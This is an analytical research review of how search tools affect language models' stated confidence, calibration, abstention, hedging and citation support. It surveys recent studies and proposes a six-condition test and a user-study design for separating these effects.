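The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here the score is (4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225. Lower is better, and a model that always states a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25.

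*Mean confidence on incorrect predictions* leaves out the right answers. The example has four wrong answers, one with a confidence of 0.9 and three with 0.6, so the mean is 0.675.

Now imagine a second model that also gets six of the ten right but states 0.6 every time.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Mean confidence on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
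| Second model | 6 of 10 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.600 |

The second model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The Brier score accounts for this and is slightly better for the first model. Mean confidence on wrong answers is better for the second model, but it would also look good for any model that sounded unsure about everything.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy (0.75 − 0.60 for the first model). Since confidence can't exceed 1, overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. Readers can use this limit to check some published figures.

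### Search and code tools in a small model

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of how tools affect a model's confidence in its wrong answers. The study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards. The model answered with no tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts.

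In half of the experiment, the model could use search to answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, which often requires combining facts from several articles. In the other half, it could run Python code to solve problems from two years of AIME, a math competition, and from the MATH-500 problem set.

The last column below is an estimate of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. It assumes the model was equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

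| Questions | Setting | Accuracy (%) | Confidence on wrong answers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No tool | 15.5 | 0.879 | 72 |
| | Search, instructions only | 34.3 | 0.901 | 56 |
| | Search, trained | 43.1 | 0.948 | 52 |
| HotpotQA | No tool | 18.7 | 0.859 | 67 |
| | Search, instructions only | 22.4 | 0.911 | 69 |
| | Search, trained | 27.4 | 0.967 | 69 |
| AIME 2024 | No tool | 12.2 | 0.968 | 85 |
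| | Code, instructions only | 4.4 | 0.915 | 87 |
| | Code, trained | 18.2 | 0.868 | 69 |
| AIME 2025 | No tool | 15.7 | 0.968 | 81 |
| | Code, instructions only | 5.8 | 0.904 | 85 |
| | Code, trained | 19.8 | 0.879 | 68 |
| MATH-500 | No tool | 63.4 | 0.971 | 34 |
| | Code, instructions only | 48.6 | 0.913 | 43 |
| | Code, trained | 77.0 | 0.890 | 12 |

The model's confidence in its wrong answers rose with search and fell with code. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search returns pages whether or not they contain the answer. The pilot didn't test that explanation.

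They describe the effect of search as worse overconfidence, which is true of the wrong answers. But on Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence on wrong answers by only 7, so the estimated overall gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 72 points to 52. A user would see fewer wrong answers in search mode, but those would sound slightly more confident. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by only 9 points, and the gap stayed about the same or grew slightly. Code with instructions alone lowered confidence on wrong answers but lowered accuracy more, so the gap widened on all three sets of math problems.

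The assumption about right answers matters little for the Natural Questions estimate, because the model got so few questions right without a tool. Even if it had been completely confident in every right answer, the gap would rise only to 74 points. For the trained search model, Xuan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.528 on Natural Questions and 0.699 on HotpotQA, close to the estimates of 52 and 69 points.

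Other limits are more serious. The confidence figures cover only questions the model got wrong in all three settings. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out every question that search helped to answer, and the remaining questions are probably the hardest. On Natural Questions, more than two-thirds of the rise in confidence came with the retraining, so a developer who added search without retraining might see a smaller effect. But retraining alone can't explain the rise, because confidence fell in the model retrained to use code. Xuan and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters and don't know whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

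The trained model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On a separate set of 1,000 short factual questions, it was right 34.8 percent of the time with that copy and 76.2 percent with a live web search service. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.61 to about 0.21. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose only from about 96 to 97 percent while its accuracy more than doubled.

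Liu and colleagues found something similar in a controlled test of two small open models. They gave each model a passage containing the right answer, then added two irrelevant passages. Average stated confidence rose. When the added passages contradicted the right one, confidence stayed about level, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by roughly a third. Text from a search can therefore make a small model more confident without giving it more evidence, and can fail to make it less confident when sources conflict.

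### Accuracy gains in larger models

Larger models gain a lot of accuracy from search on short factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini models with search on and off, using 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each. Search raised accuracy to around 90 percent. But the same models did better without search on ArenaHard-v2, in which a model judges answers to difficult general chat prompts. If Gemini sounded surer with search on for both kinds of request, the added confidence would be justified only for the factual questions.

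Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar split. In the reruns by Amani and colleagues, on prompts where each model had chosen to search, searching raised average factuality from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3, and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, but Claude's average fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Only 67 to 77 percent of the model judge's ratings came within one point of a person's, so this small drop isn't strong evidence that searching made Claude less factual. But the results on these prompts don't justify Claude sounding more certain about its facts after searching.

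Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested the same Claude model and three other models on simple factual questions. The updated version of the paper covers experiments from August 2026. Its 783 questions are about facts tied to a specific date before the models' training ended, such as who led an organization in 2016. Each model gave a short answer and stated its confidence, once with search disabled and once with up to two searches allowed.

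| Model | Accuracy, closed-book (%) | Accuracy, search (%) | ECE, closed-book | ECE, search | Most ECE that overconfidence could explain, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4 | 74.7 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5 | 90.7 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 86.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The numbers don't fit Kale's conclusion that search made all four models systematically overconfident. GPT-5-mini got 15.4 percent of its search answers wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.15 of its ECE of 0.27. The rest would have to come from answers that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a Brier score of 0.41 with search, worse than the 0.25 it would get by stating 0.5 every time. Since it was right 86.8 percent of the time, it could score that badly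 only by giving low confidence to many right answers.

Some of the paper's counts also conflict with its accuracy figures. One table lists 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong without search, but an accuracy of 75.5 percent would mean about 192. Finding the error would require recalculating the results from the raw answers. For now, the paper is decent evidence that search improves accuracy on simple questions, but poor evidence that it inflates confidence.

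The counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 do match its accuracy. On questions where it searched, search corrected 295 of 438 wrong answers and made 33 of 243 right answers wrong. A developer would gladly accept that result, but an answer can still be wrong after a search, even when the model could have answered correctly without one.

The models were less accurate on current facts, where people need search most. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently holds an office, the four models were right only 61 to 71 percent of the time. The questions about older facts were different, so the drop doesn't precisely measure how much harder current facts are. Still, a tone that suits GPT-5's 91 percent accuracy on older facts would be too confident for its 71 percent on current ones.

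Other evidence on whether search improves calibration is also mixed. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, found that search helped with economic and sports questions but was often neutral or harmful in politics, science and technology. The paper also cites a 2025 result in which search improved calibration on general questions. A developer should therefore measure the gap for each type of question the product receives, since an average could hide a large gap for one type.

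### Fewer abstentions

Abstaining is the strongest form of hedging, and several studies have tested whether models abstain less when they have retrieved text. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved text and 52 percent with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4 to 31.2 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. These models are now old, and the fact that Gemini abstained on every question without retrieved text suggests that its prompt strongly affected its result.

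It is good that a model abstains less often if the text it is given contains the answer. Joren and colleagues call a text "sufficient context" if it has enough information for a definite answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge this for each text, and its judgments matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult examples. When the text was insufficient, the larger models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But they also answered 35 to 62 percent of these questions correctly, partly from what they had learned in training, so making a model abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose many correct answers.

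In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested abstention more directly, using questions with no proper answer. Some asked about the future, some assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others were ambiguous ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). They paired these with similar answerable questions, for a total of 1,188. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or essential caveats without committing to an answer, so the measure overlaps with hedging.

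Across nine models, searching a recent copy of Wikipedia raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. But the models correctly abstained on unanswerable questions less often, with the rate falling from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Much of that drop came from one very small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8 to 27.5 percent. For the other eight, correct abstention fell by only about 2.5 points on average, while accuracy rose by nearly 13. Six of those eight also searched the live web, which lowered their correct abstention more, from about 52.5 percent without search to 46.5 percent.

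Xie and colleagues suggest that the cause may partly be that people mostly write about what is known and rarely point out that a question has no answer. Only 13 to 22 percent of the pages retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question had no answer. When all the relevant pages contained such a sign, the models correctly abstained about 90 percent of the time or more. When all of them seemed to offer an answer, the models abstained less than 20 percent of the time. The comparison groups questions by the pages the searches happened to return, so the questions themselves may also differ between groups.

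For a product, the size of the problem depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. Half of the test questions were unanswerable, surely a higher share than in real use. If 5 percent of questions were unanswerable, searching Wikipedia would gain the eight models about 12 right answers per 100 questions and lose them about 0.1 correct abstentions. Most users would be better off, but the few who asked unanswerable questions would be slightly more likely to get an answer when the model should have abstained.

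### Whether the cited pages support the answer

An answer can be right even when its citations don't support it. The citations then mislead the reader about how well the model has backed up the answer.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, audited assurance and citation support together. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to nine public search and deep research systems. Of these, 168 were leading questions on debated topics, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and experts in various fields had contributed the rest. A model split each answer into statements and labeled them, and the researchers calculated several scores from the labels:

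- An answer to a debate question is *one-sided* unless it contains statements both for and against.
- It is *overconfident* if it is one-sided and a model judge also gives its tone the top rating for confidence, 5 out of 5.
- A relevant statement is *unsupported* if none of the sources listed with the answer backs it.
- *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations whose page supports the statement they are attached to.

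Under this score, a confident, one-sided answer to a debate question counts as "overconfident" whether or not it is wrong, even if the evidence mostly favors one side. A wrong answer to an expert's question is never counted, because the score covers only debate questions.

The judge's confidence ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its ratings of whether a source supports a statement correlated at only 0.62. Each check used 100 items. These correlations are high enough to detect large differences between systems, but not to rank systems a few points apart.

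| System | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Unsupported statements (%) | Citation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 58.9 | 31.4 |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 |

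(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3 percent.)

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that deep research modes are less overconfident than ordinary search modes. The clearest support comes from Perplexity, whose ordinary search gave one-sided answers to more than 83 percent of debate questions and very confident answers to over 90 percent. If "very confident" means the top rating, at least 73 percent of the answers were overconfident, compared with 5.6 percent in deep research mode. For GPT-5, the difference between modes was only 1.2 percentage points, or about two answers out of 168.

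GPT-5's deep research mode was about as likely as ordinary search to sound overconfident, but it supported its statements far better. Unsupported statements fell from 58.9 to 12.5 percent, and citation accuracy rose from 31.4 to 79.1 percent. Copilot was never overconfident by this measure, but nearly all its debate answers were one-sided. Few of its relevant statements had support, so a cautious tone is no better a guide to the evidence than a confident one.

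Some of the worst figures look doubtful. If 97.5 percent of Perplexity's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, it is hard to see how 58 percent of its citations could be accurate, unless most of the accurate ones were attached to statements the model had labeled irrelevant. About 15 percent of links also failed to load, often because of paywalls, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would count as unsupported.

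Other tests give widely varying figures for citation support, partly because they define it differently, so readers learn very little from a citation score if the developer quoting it doesn't name the test. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's deep research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On another, drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system reached only 65 percent for citation quality and 68 percent for factual accuracy.

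A report's conclusion can be too strong even when every citation is accurate. Suppose a report cites two trials that found a drug helped adults and one that found no benefit in children. Two of the trials support the conclusion "the drug works", but it claims more than the three show together. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this *smoothing*. They extracted the main conclusions from each report, then had one model search the cited documents for support and another look for evidence that limited or contradicted each conclusion. A judge model then rated each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A rating of 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstated the evidence, and 4 or more means it did so severely.

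The table gives the range across four sets of research questions for the commercial systems they tested.

| System | Materially too strong (% of claims) | Severely too strong (% of claims) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with search | 25–27 | 1–3 |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with search | 23–32 | 2–4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54 | 3–9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60 | 5–9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93 | 23–35 |

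These are among the most recent figures on unearned assurance in search answers, and they are high even for the best systems. They are also a closer measure of tone than stated confidence is, because each extracted claim keeps the hedges and limits it had in the report. But Singha Roy and colleagues had no reports written without sources for comparison, so the figures can't show whether search makes overstatement more or less common.

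Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, with Gemini at the extreme, although the relationship fell just short of statistical significance. Within a single system, the number of documents made almost no difference to how much it overstated. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, yet it overstated less than most of the others. Singha Roy and colleagues found that engaging with the full documents can reduce smoothing, but a reader of a finished report can't tell which linked pages the model opened.

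## Finding which part of the system causes the change

A developer whose model sounds too sure in search mode needs to know what to change. Editing an instruction takes minutes and retraining a model can take weeks, but neither will help if users are reacting to links that the product's code adds to the answer afterward. Five parts of the system could be responsible, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

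| Candidate cause | What it could change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that come with the tool | Anything the model writes | Fairly direct for abstentions in one test; conjecture for tone |
| Wording taken over from retrieved pages | Vocabulary, formality, hedging | Direct for single words in small models; conjecture for tone |
| Training that rewards cited, detailed answers | Anything the model writes | Direct that training affects citation format, and stated confidence in one small model; conjecture for tone |
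| Product code | Links and source panels | Direct |
| Providers' display rules | How visible the links are | The rules are public, but nobody seems to have measured how many developers follow them |

### Which system writes the answer

Before testing any of these, it helps to check that the same model writes the answer with search on and off. In OpenAI's quick form of search for non-reasoning models, "the model simply passes along the search tool's responses", so turning on search changes which system writes the answer as well as the information in it.

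Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's search tool to GPT-4o-mini, a non-reasoning model. If OpenAI's description fits the version they used, the 40 percent fall in hedging per word may partly come from comparing answers written by GPT-4o-mini with answers written by another part of the system. Asking GPT-4o-mini to hedge more might then do little. Reasoning models read the search results and write the answer themselves, so they are better for finding what causes the change.

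### Instructions that come with the tool

Adding a search tool usually also adds a description of the tool to the model's context, and sometimes rules for searching and citing. The model processes this text like the rest of its context, so it can affect tone even when no search takes place. A rule such as "be brief and factual" would probably reduce hedging in every answer.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers who build their own citation systems, has sample rules of this kind. Some only cover placement, such as putting citations after punctuation. Others could make an answer sound more or less certain. One optional rule, "Ensure more than half of citations come from widely recognized authoritative outlets", favors formally written sources. Another has the model describe conflicts between its sources, which should make the answer sound less certain.

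A developer can also change the tone by copying an example request. OpenAI's sample request for a long search, about the economics of the drug semaglutide, calls for specific figures and includes the instruction to "be analytical, avoid generalities". Comparing its output with the answer to a plain question asked without search would measure the effect of those instructions as well as the effect of the search.

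The instructions that consumer products use are harder to find out. Anthropic's *System prompts* page publishes one version of the core instructions for Claude's apps, which applies to some chats with web search off. The instructions differ when search is on. The programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the published text also leaves out the tool descriptions. That September, he asked Claude about a rule missing from the published prompt. Claude replied that its context gains extra blocks depending on which features are on, including one with guidelines for web search and citations. Models can be wrong about their own context, but this reply fits what Anthropic has disclosed.

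xAI publishes some of its prompts for Grok, which makes their effects easier to study. In July 2025, as Willison (2025) reported, xAI explained that Grok 4 had answered questions about its own opinions by searching for what xAI or Elon Musk had said. It added a line telling the model to rely on its "independent analysis". An outsider could run the same questions with the old and new prompts to find out what the line changed.

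*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gives the clearest sign that instructions can change how confident a model sounds. It tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it received. When the passages were true but off-topic, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it was right 83.7 percent of the time, about six percentage points more often than with properly retrieved ones. For example, it correctly said without passages that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with retrieved passages it replied that it didn't have enough information.

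The rule only makes sense with passages, so the closed-book runs used a different instruction, and the comparison doesn't isolate the rule perfectly. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why a model that knows most of the answers would abstain every time. Search had the opposite effect on GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the instructions, models can be much more cautious with retrieved text than without it, or somewhat less cautious.

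### Wording taken over from retrieved pages

Retrieved pages bring their style into the context along with their facts. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) identifies a simple mechanism, *contextual entrainment*, that could carry some of that style into the answer. Once a word has appeared in the context, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, even if it is unrelated to the question.

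Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each model continued a sentence such as "Greece is located on the continent of", with or without a short text in front of it. The text was a related fact ("Japan is in Asia"), an unrelated fact, a false statement or a single random word. The researchers measured how adding the text changed the probability that the model would produce the text's key word, such as "Asia" in the related fact. Without the text, that probability was usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and adding the text could make it 10 to 100 times higher. Even random words became more likely, and false statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

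Niu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that cause the effect. Attention heads are components that let a model draw on earlier text when it chooses the next word, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. For questions about capital cities, 36 heads produced most of the effect. A distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next words when the context didn't mention it, and about 38th when it did. With the 36 heads disabled, mentioning the city raised it only to about 1,290th, and the model's other abilities barely declined. The correct capital ranked first throughout, so entrainment can shift the odds of particular words without changing the answer.

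The same mechanism could make "reportedly" more likely in an answer based on news pages. It explains missing hedges less well. Entrainment raises the probability of words on the page, and it lowers the probability of "perhaps" only indirectly, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. A page full of hedges should make hedges more likely in the answer. Niu and colleagues didn't test tone. A word that starts at 1 in 100,000 is also still rare after a hundredfold increase.

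Kang and McCosker (2026), in *TA-RAG*, argue more broadly that retrieved documents carry their tone into an answer and weaken the effect of any instruction to write differently. In their example, a support service for people with HIV retrieves a clinical guideline and repeats its term "HIV patient", although the community prefers "person living with HIV". The claim is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and reports no measurements. Its argument that documents affect the answer before instructions do is also doubtful, because a model draws on its whole context for every word it writes.

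The most relevant data on a real search tool come from a part of *Answer Bubbles* that compares answers with the pages they cite. Huang and colleagues split answers to 1,100 questions per system into single facts and cut the cited pages into blocks of about 100 words. A smaller language model then estimated how likely each block was to support each fact. A page's score for a fact was the score of its best block, and its coverage was the average of its scores over the facts. Comparing a page's coverage with the average for all pages cited in the same answer shows which pages the answer drew on most.

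Pages containing causal words such as "because" or certainty words such as "definitely" had above-average coverage in both GPT-4o-mini and Google's AI Overviews. Coverage of pages with causal language was typically about 7 percentage points above average. Coverage of highly subjective pages was below average, by 2.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 points for Google. Huang and colleagues conclude that these systems draw more on assertive, explanatory prose and then write with more certainty than their sources justify.

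Low coverage of cautious pages could mean that the model ignored them, or that it used them but dropped their hedges. If the model turns a page's "the bridge may have opened in 1932" into "the bridge opened in 1932", the page doesn't fully support the answer, so its coverage is low even though the model relied on it. A developer would fix ignored pages and dropped hedges in different ways.

Page length also complicates the result, because each page is scored by its best block and long pages have more blocks. Long pages are also more likely to contain a "because" somewhere. For GPT-4o-mini, coverage of pages under 200 words was 13.4 points below average. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all of a page's blocks in a smaller sample, coverage of short pages rose from 14.8 points below average to 1.8 above. They don't report this recalculation for causal or certain language, so the preference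 for assertive pages might shrink in the same way.

GPT-4o-mini had formal prose to draw on. Encyclopedias and other reference sites made up 27.3 percent of the domains it cited, while social media and forums made up 0.1 percent. In Google's overviews, which were less formal, the shares were 10.3 and 8.5 percent. This difference is consistent with answers taking on the register of their sources, but the two products differ in many other ways.

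Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*. They asked ChatGPT and Gemini models 544 opinion questions, such as whether free university education helps a state's economy, and collected up to 100 results per question from each of Google and Bing. The models' answers relied almost entirely on facts and logic, while the web pages also included arguments from morality, practical consequences, authority and emotion.

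This would be evidence against takeover if the models had read the pages, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't mention giving them a search tool. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for a position and a brief explanation in a fixed data format. The results are a useful baseline for how models argue without search. If the same models argued more from morality and emotion once they had the pages, that would point to takeover. On questions of opinion, then, takeover could make models sound less like a reference work, which is the reverse of its usual effect.

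### Training on search answers

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. If raters favor long answers with many citations, as users have in some tests, a model can learn to write that way whenever its context contains search results. It would then keep that style even when its instructions were neutral or the retrieved pages were informal.

OpenAI confirms that training shapes at least the format of its models' citations. It recommends certain citation markers to developers because they "closely match the markers our models are trained on". This doesn't show whether training affects tone, or what the training rewarded. The closest evidence on how assured a model sounds comes from Xuan and colleagues, who tested a small Qwen model on Natural Questions. The model's confidence in its wrong answers rose mostly because of retraining for search,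 rather than access to the search tool itself. But they measured the confidence the model stated, not its tone.

Outsiders can't undo the training of a commercial model, but with an open model, a researcher could give the same pages and instructions to the versions from before and after search training. Any difference in tone would then come from the training.

### Links, source panels and display rules

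Product code turns the model's output into what users see. Gemini's answer can arrive without links in its text. Google sends the source URLs separately, along with the start and end of the passage each one supports, and leaves developers to write the code that displays them. Google's documentation lists building user trust among the benefits of showing sources.

According to xAI's *Citations* page, Grok's answers include links in the text by default when developers connect through the Responses interface, but not when they use xAI's own Python library. Two developers could therefore use the same model and the same tool, and only one of their products would show links, without either developer choosing this.

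Some providers also have rules about what developers must display. OpenAI's documentation states that "inline citations must be made clearly visible and clickable in your user interface". The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *web search tool* page had the same wording. The current version doesn't, though citations are still "always enabled". Anthropic may have moved the rule elsewhere or dropped it. Google requires developers who use its search tool to enable Search Suggestions, a display element that encourages further searches.

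The code and the rules don't normally change the wording of an answer. A researcher can see what they add by saving the model's raw output and comparing it with a copy of the screen that users see. In xAI's sample answer about the company, for example, the raw text already contains a bold opening sentence, a "Key Details" heading and a bulleted list, so the model produced those itself. A panel of sources that appears only on the screen would come from the product.

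### The six-condition test

The other three causes affect what the model writes, so to separate them, the researcher generates new answers to the same questions under six conditions. The researcher removes links from all the answers before scoring them. The rates in this example are invented.

| Condition | Share of claims with a hedge (invented) |
|---|---|
| No tool | 30% |
| Tool listed but unused | 28% |
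| Tool used | 16% |
| Same pages pasted in, no tool | 21% |
| Irrelevant pages pasted in, no tool | 29% |
| Tool used, citation instructions removed | 18% |

Each comparison isolates something different.

| From | To | What the difference isolates | Change in points (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | Tool listed but unused | The tool's description and instructions | −2 |
| Tool listed but unused | Tool used | Everything that follows from searching | −12 |
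| No tool | Same pages pasted in | The pages' facts and wording | −9 |
| No tool | Irrelevant pages pasted in | Having page text in the context at all | −1 |
| Same pages pasted in | Tool used | What the tool adds beyond the pages | −5 |
| Citation instructions removed | Tool used | The citation instructions | −2 |

In this example, search lowers the share of hedged claims by 14 points, from 30 to 16 percent. The pages account for 9 of those points and the tool for the other 5. Just listing the tool produces 2 of those 5 points.

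Citation instructions also account for 2 points, but these may overlap with the 2 that come from listing the tool. If they are the same 2 points, 3 are left to attribute to training that responds to a search call. If the citation instructions matter only once there are pages to cite, 1 point is left. Either way, rewriting every instruction would restore at most 4 of the 14 points, so this developer should first look at how the model handles page text.

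The 9 points attributed to the pages could still be justified if the pages answered the questions. The irrelevant pages can't answer them, so a large drop with those pages would suggest that the model was copying their style. The drop in the example is only 1 point, but a model might copy more from pages that it uses.

A stronger test would be to rewrite the relevant pages as casual forum posts with the same facts and the same degree of certainty. If the share of hedged claims then rose from 21 to 26 percent, about 5 of the 9 points would come from the pages' wording. In *Align Documents to Questions*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a model that rewrites retrieved documents in a new style, and they checked its training examples for factual consistency. They built it because models often favor fluent but made-up text over accurate but badly organized evidence, so style affects which evidence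 a model uses.

This subtraction assumes that the effects of the causes add up. They might not if, for example, a model that has to cite its sources also follows their wording more closely. Pasting in the pages with the tool also listed would check for this. The test would need about 800 questions to detect the 2-point effect of listing the tool, if that effect had a standard deviation of 20 points.

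### Running the conditions on real products

Every condition except the closed-book one has a practical difficulty. For the condition with an unused tool, a researcher can't select the answers for which the model chose not to search, because those questions tend to be easier. Listing the tool and blocking calls to it for every question is better, but some interfaces may then leave the tool's description out of the context. Anthropic reports the number of input tokens (word fragments) in each request. If listing the tool doesn't raise that number, the condition is the same as having no tool.

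Pasting in "the same pages" means pasting in the text the model received, which providers don't always reveal. OpenAI gives the pages' addresses, but a page's full text may differ from what the tool returned. Anthropic returns the text encrypted. With newer versions of its tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they reach its context, so the model may work from a small part of each page. Developers can turn this filtering off.

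The cleanest solution is to build a search tool that returns stored text, then paste the same text into the prompt for the condition without a tool. Anthropic has a format for supplying search results from a custom tool, with citations off by default. OpenAI's citation guide gives parallel instructions for pages that arrive through a tool and pages pasted into the prompt, which helps keep the citation rules similar in both conditions. This setup shows how the model responds to a search tool in general, but not the effect of a provider's hidden instructions.

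Irrelevant pages should match the relevant ones in length and formality, so that neither can explain a difference between the two conditions. The prompt must not restrict the model to the pages, or it may abstain on everything, like the model in *In RAG We Trust?* Researchers should count abstentions separately in any case, since a single refusal to answer would barely change a count of hedged claims.

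Researchers can easily remove citation instructions from a custom tool but may be unable to remove them from a provider's own. xAI offers a setting that turns off links in the text while leaving search on, but it doesn't document whether the setting changes the model's instructions or deletes the links afterward. Comparing the remaining prose over repeated runs with the setting on and off would help show which, because deleting links shouldn't change the rest of the wording. A model may cite sources without instructions because of its training, and researchers should report these citations rather than discard the answers.

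## Designing a user test that separates presentation from correctness

The six-condition test measures how search changes the text of an answer, but it can't show whether readers then believe the answer more, or whether they should. That takes an experiment with people that does more than ask how much they trust answers from each mode.

### Why a trust rating falls short

A cue can make people more likely to believe every answer, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In this invented example, people see 100 right and 100 wrong answers in each of three versions and decide whether to adopt each answer.

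| Version (invented) | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted | All answers adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Confident wording | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Quotation from the cited page | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Confident wording makes people adopt 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The quotation makes them adopt 10 more right answers and 10 fewer wrong ones. Trust ratings would probably follow the total number of answers adopted, so confident wording would look like a success and the quotation would seem to have no effect.

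Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found a real cue that behaved like the confident wording. They showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a snake plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. For about 4,100 of them, the screenshot also expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or a sentence. Both right and wrong answers carried these cues, so the cues gave no information about correctness. They still changed people's accuracy ratings as much as correctness did. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, the same averages as right and wrong answers. The effect of the confidence cue did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

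### Crossing correctness with presentation

For each question, the researcher writes a right answer and a plausible wrong one, then presents each in both the closed-book manner and the search manner, which makes four versions. Each participant sees a question only once, in a randomly chosen version. Across the experiment, every question appears in every version, so no version gets all the hard questions.

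The texts in both manners have to contain the same facts. One way to ensure this is to start from a list of claims, have a model write them in each manner, and ask someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test to list the claims in each text. Hedges complicate the check, because "probably opened in 1932" arguably claims less than "opened in 1932". If hedging is one of the things the test varies, the claims need to match only after the hedges are removed.

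Changing wording, layout and links together shows their combined effect. Varying them separately shows which of them is responsible, but adding correctness as a fourth factor brings the test to 16 versions. It makes sense to test the three together first and separate them only if the combination has an effect.

In such an experiment, hedges appear equally often on right and wrong answers, so users can't use them to tell which answers are right. In a real product, hedges may be more common on wrong answers and therefore useful to users. Suppose confident wording raises agreement from 60 to 75 percent whether the answer is right or wrong, and a product uses it for 90 percent of its right answers but only 50 percent of its wrong ones. Users would then agree with 73.5 percent of the right answers and 67.5 percent of the wrong ones. To predict how a product will affect its users, a researcher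 therefore needs both the experiment and an audit of how the product words its right and wrong answers.

The main measure is agreement: whether the participant's final answer matches the model's. Participants should also state their confidence in that answer, and the software should log which links they open and how long they take. Clicks and time help show whether people checked the model's answer or just accepted it.

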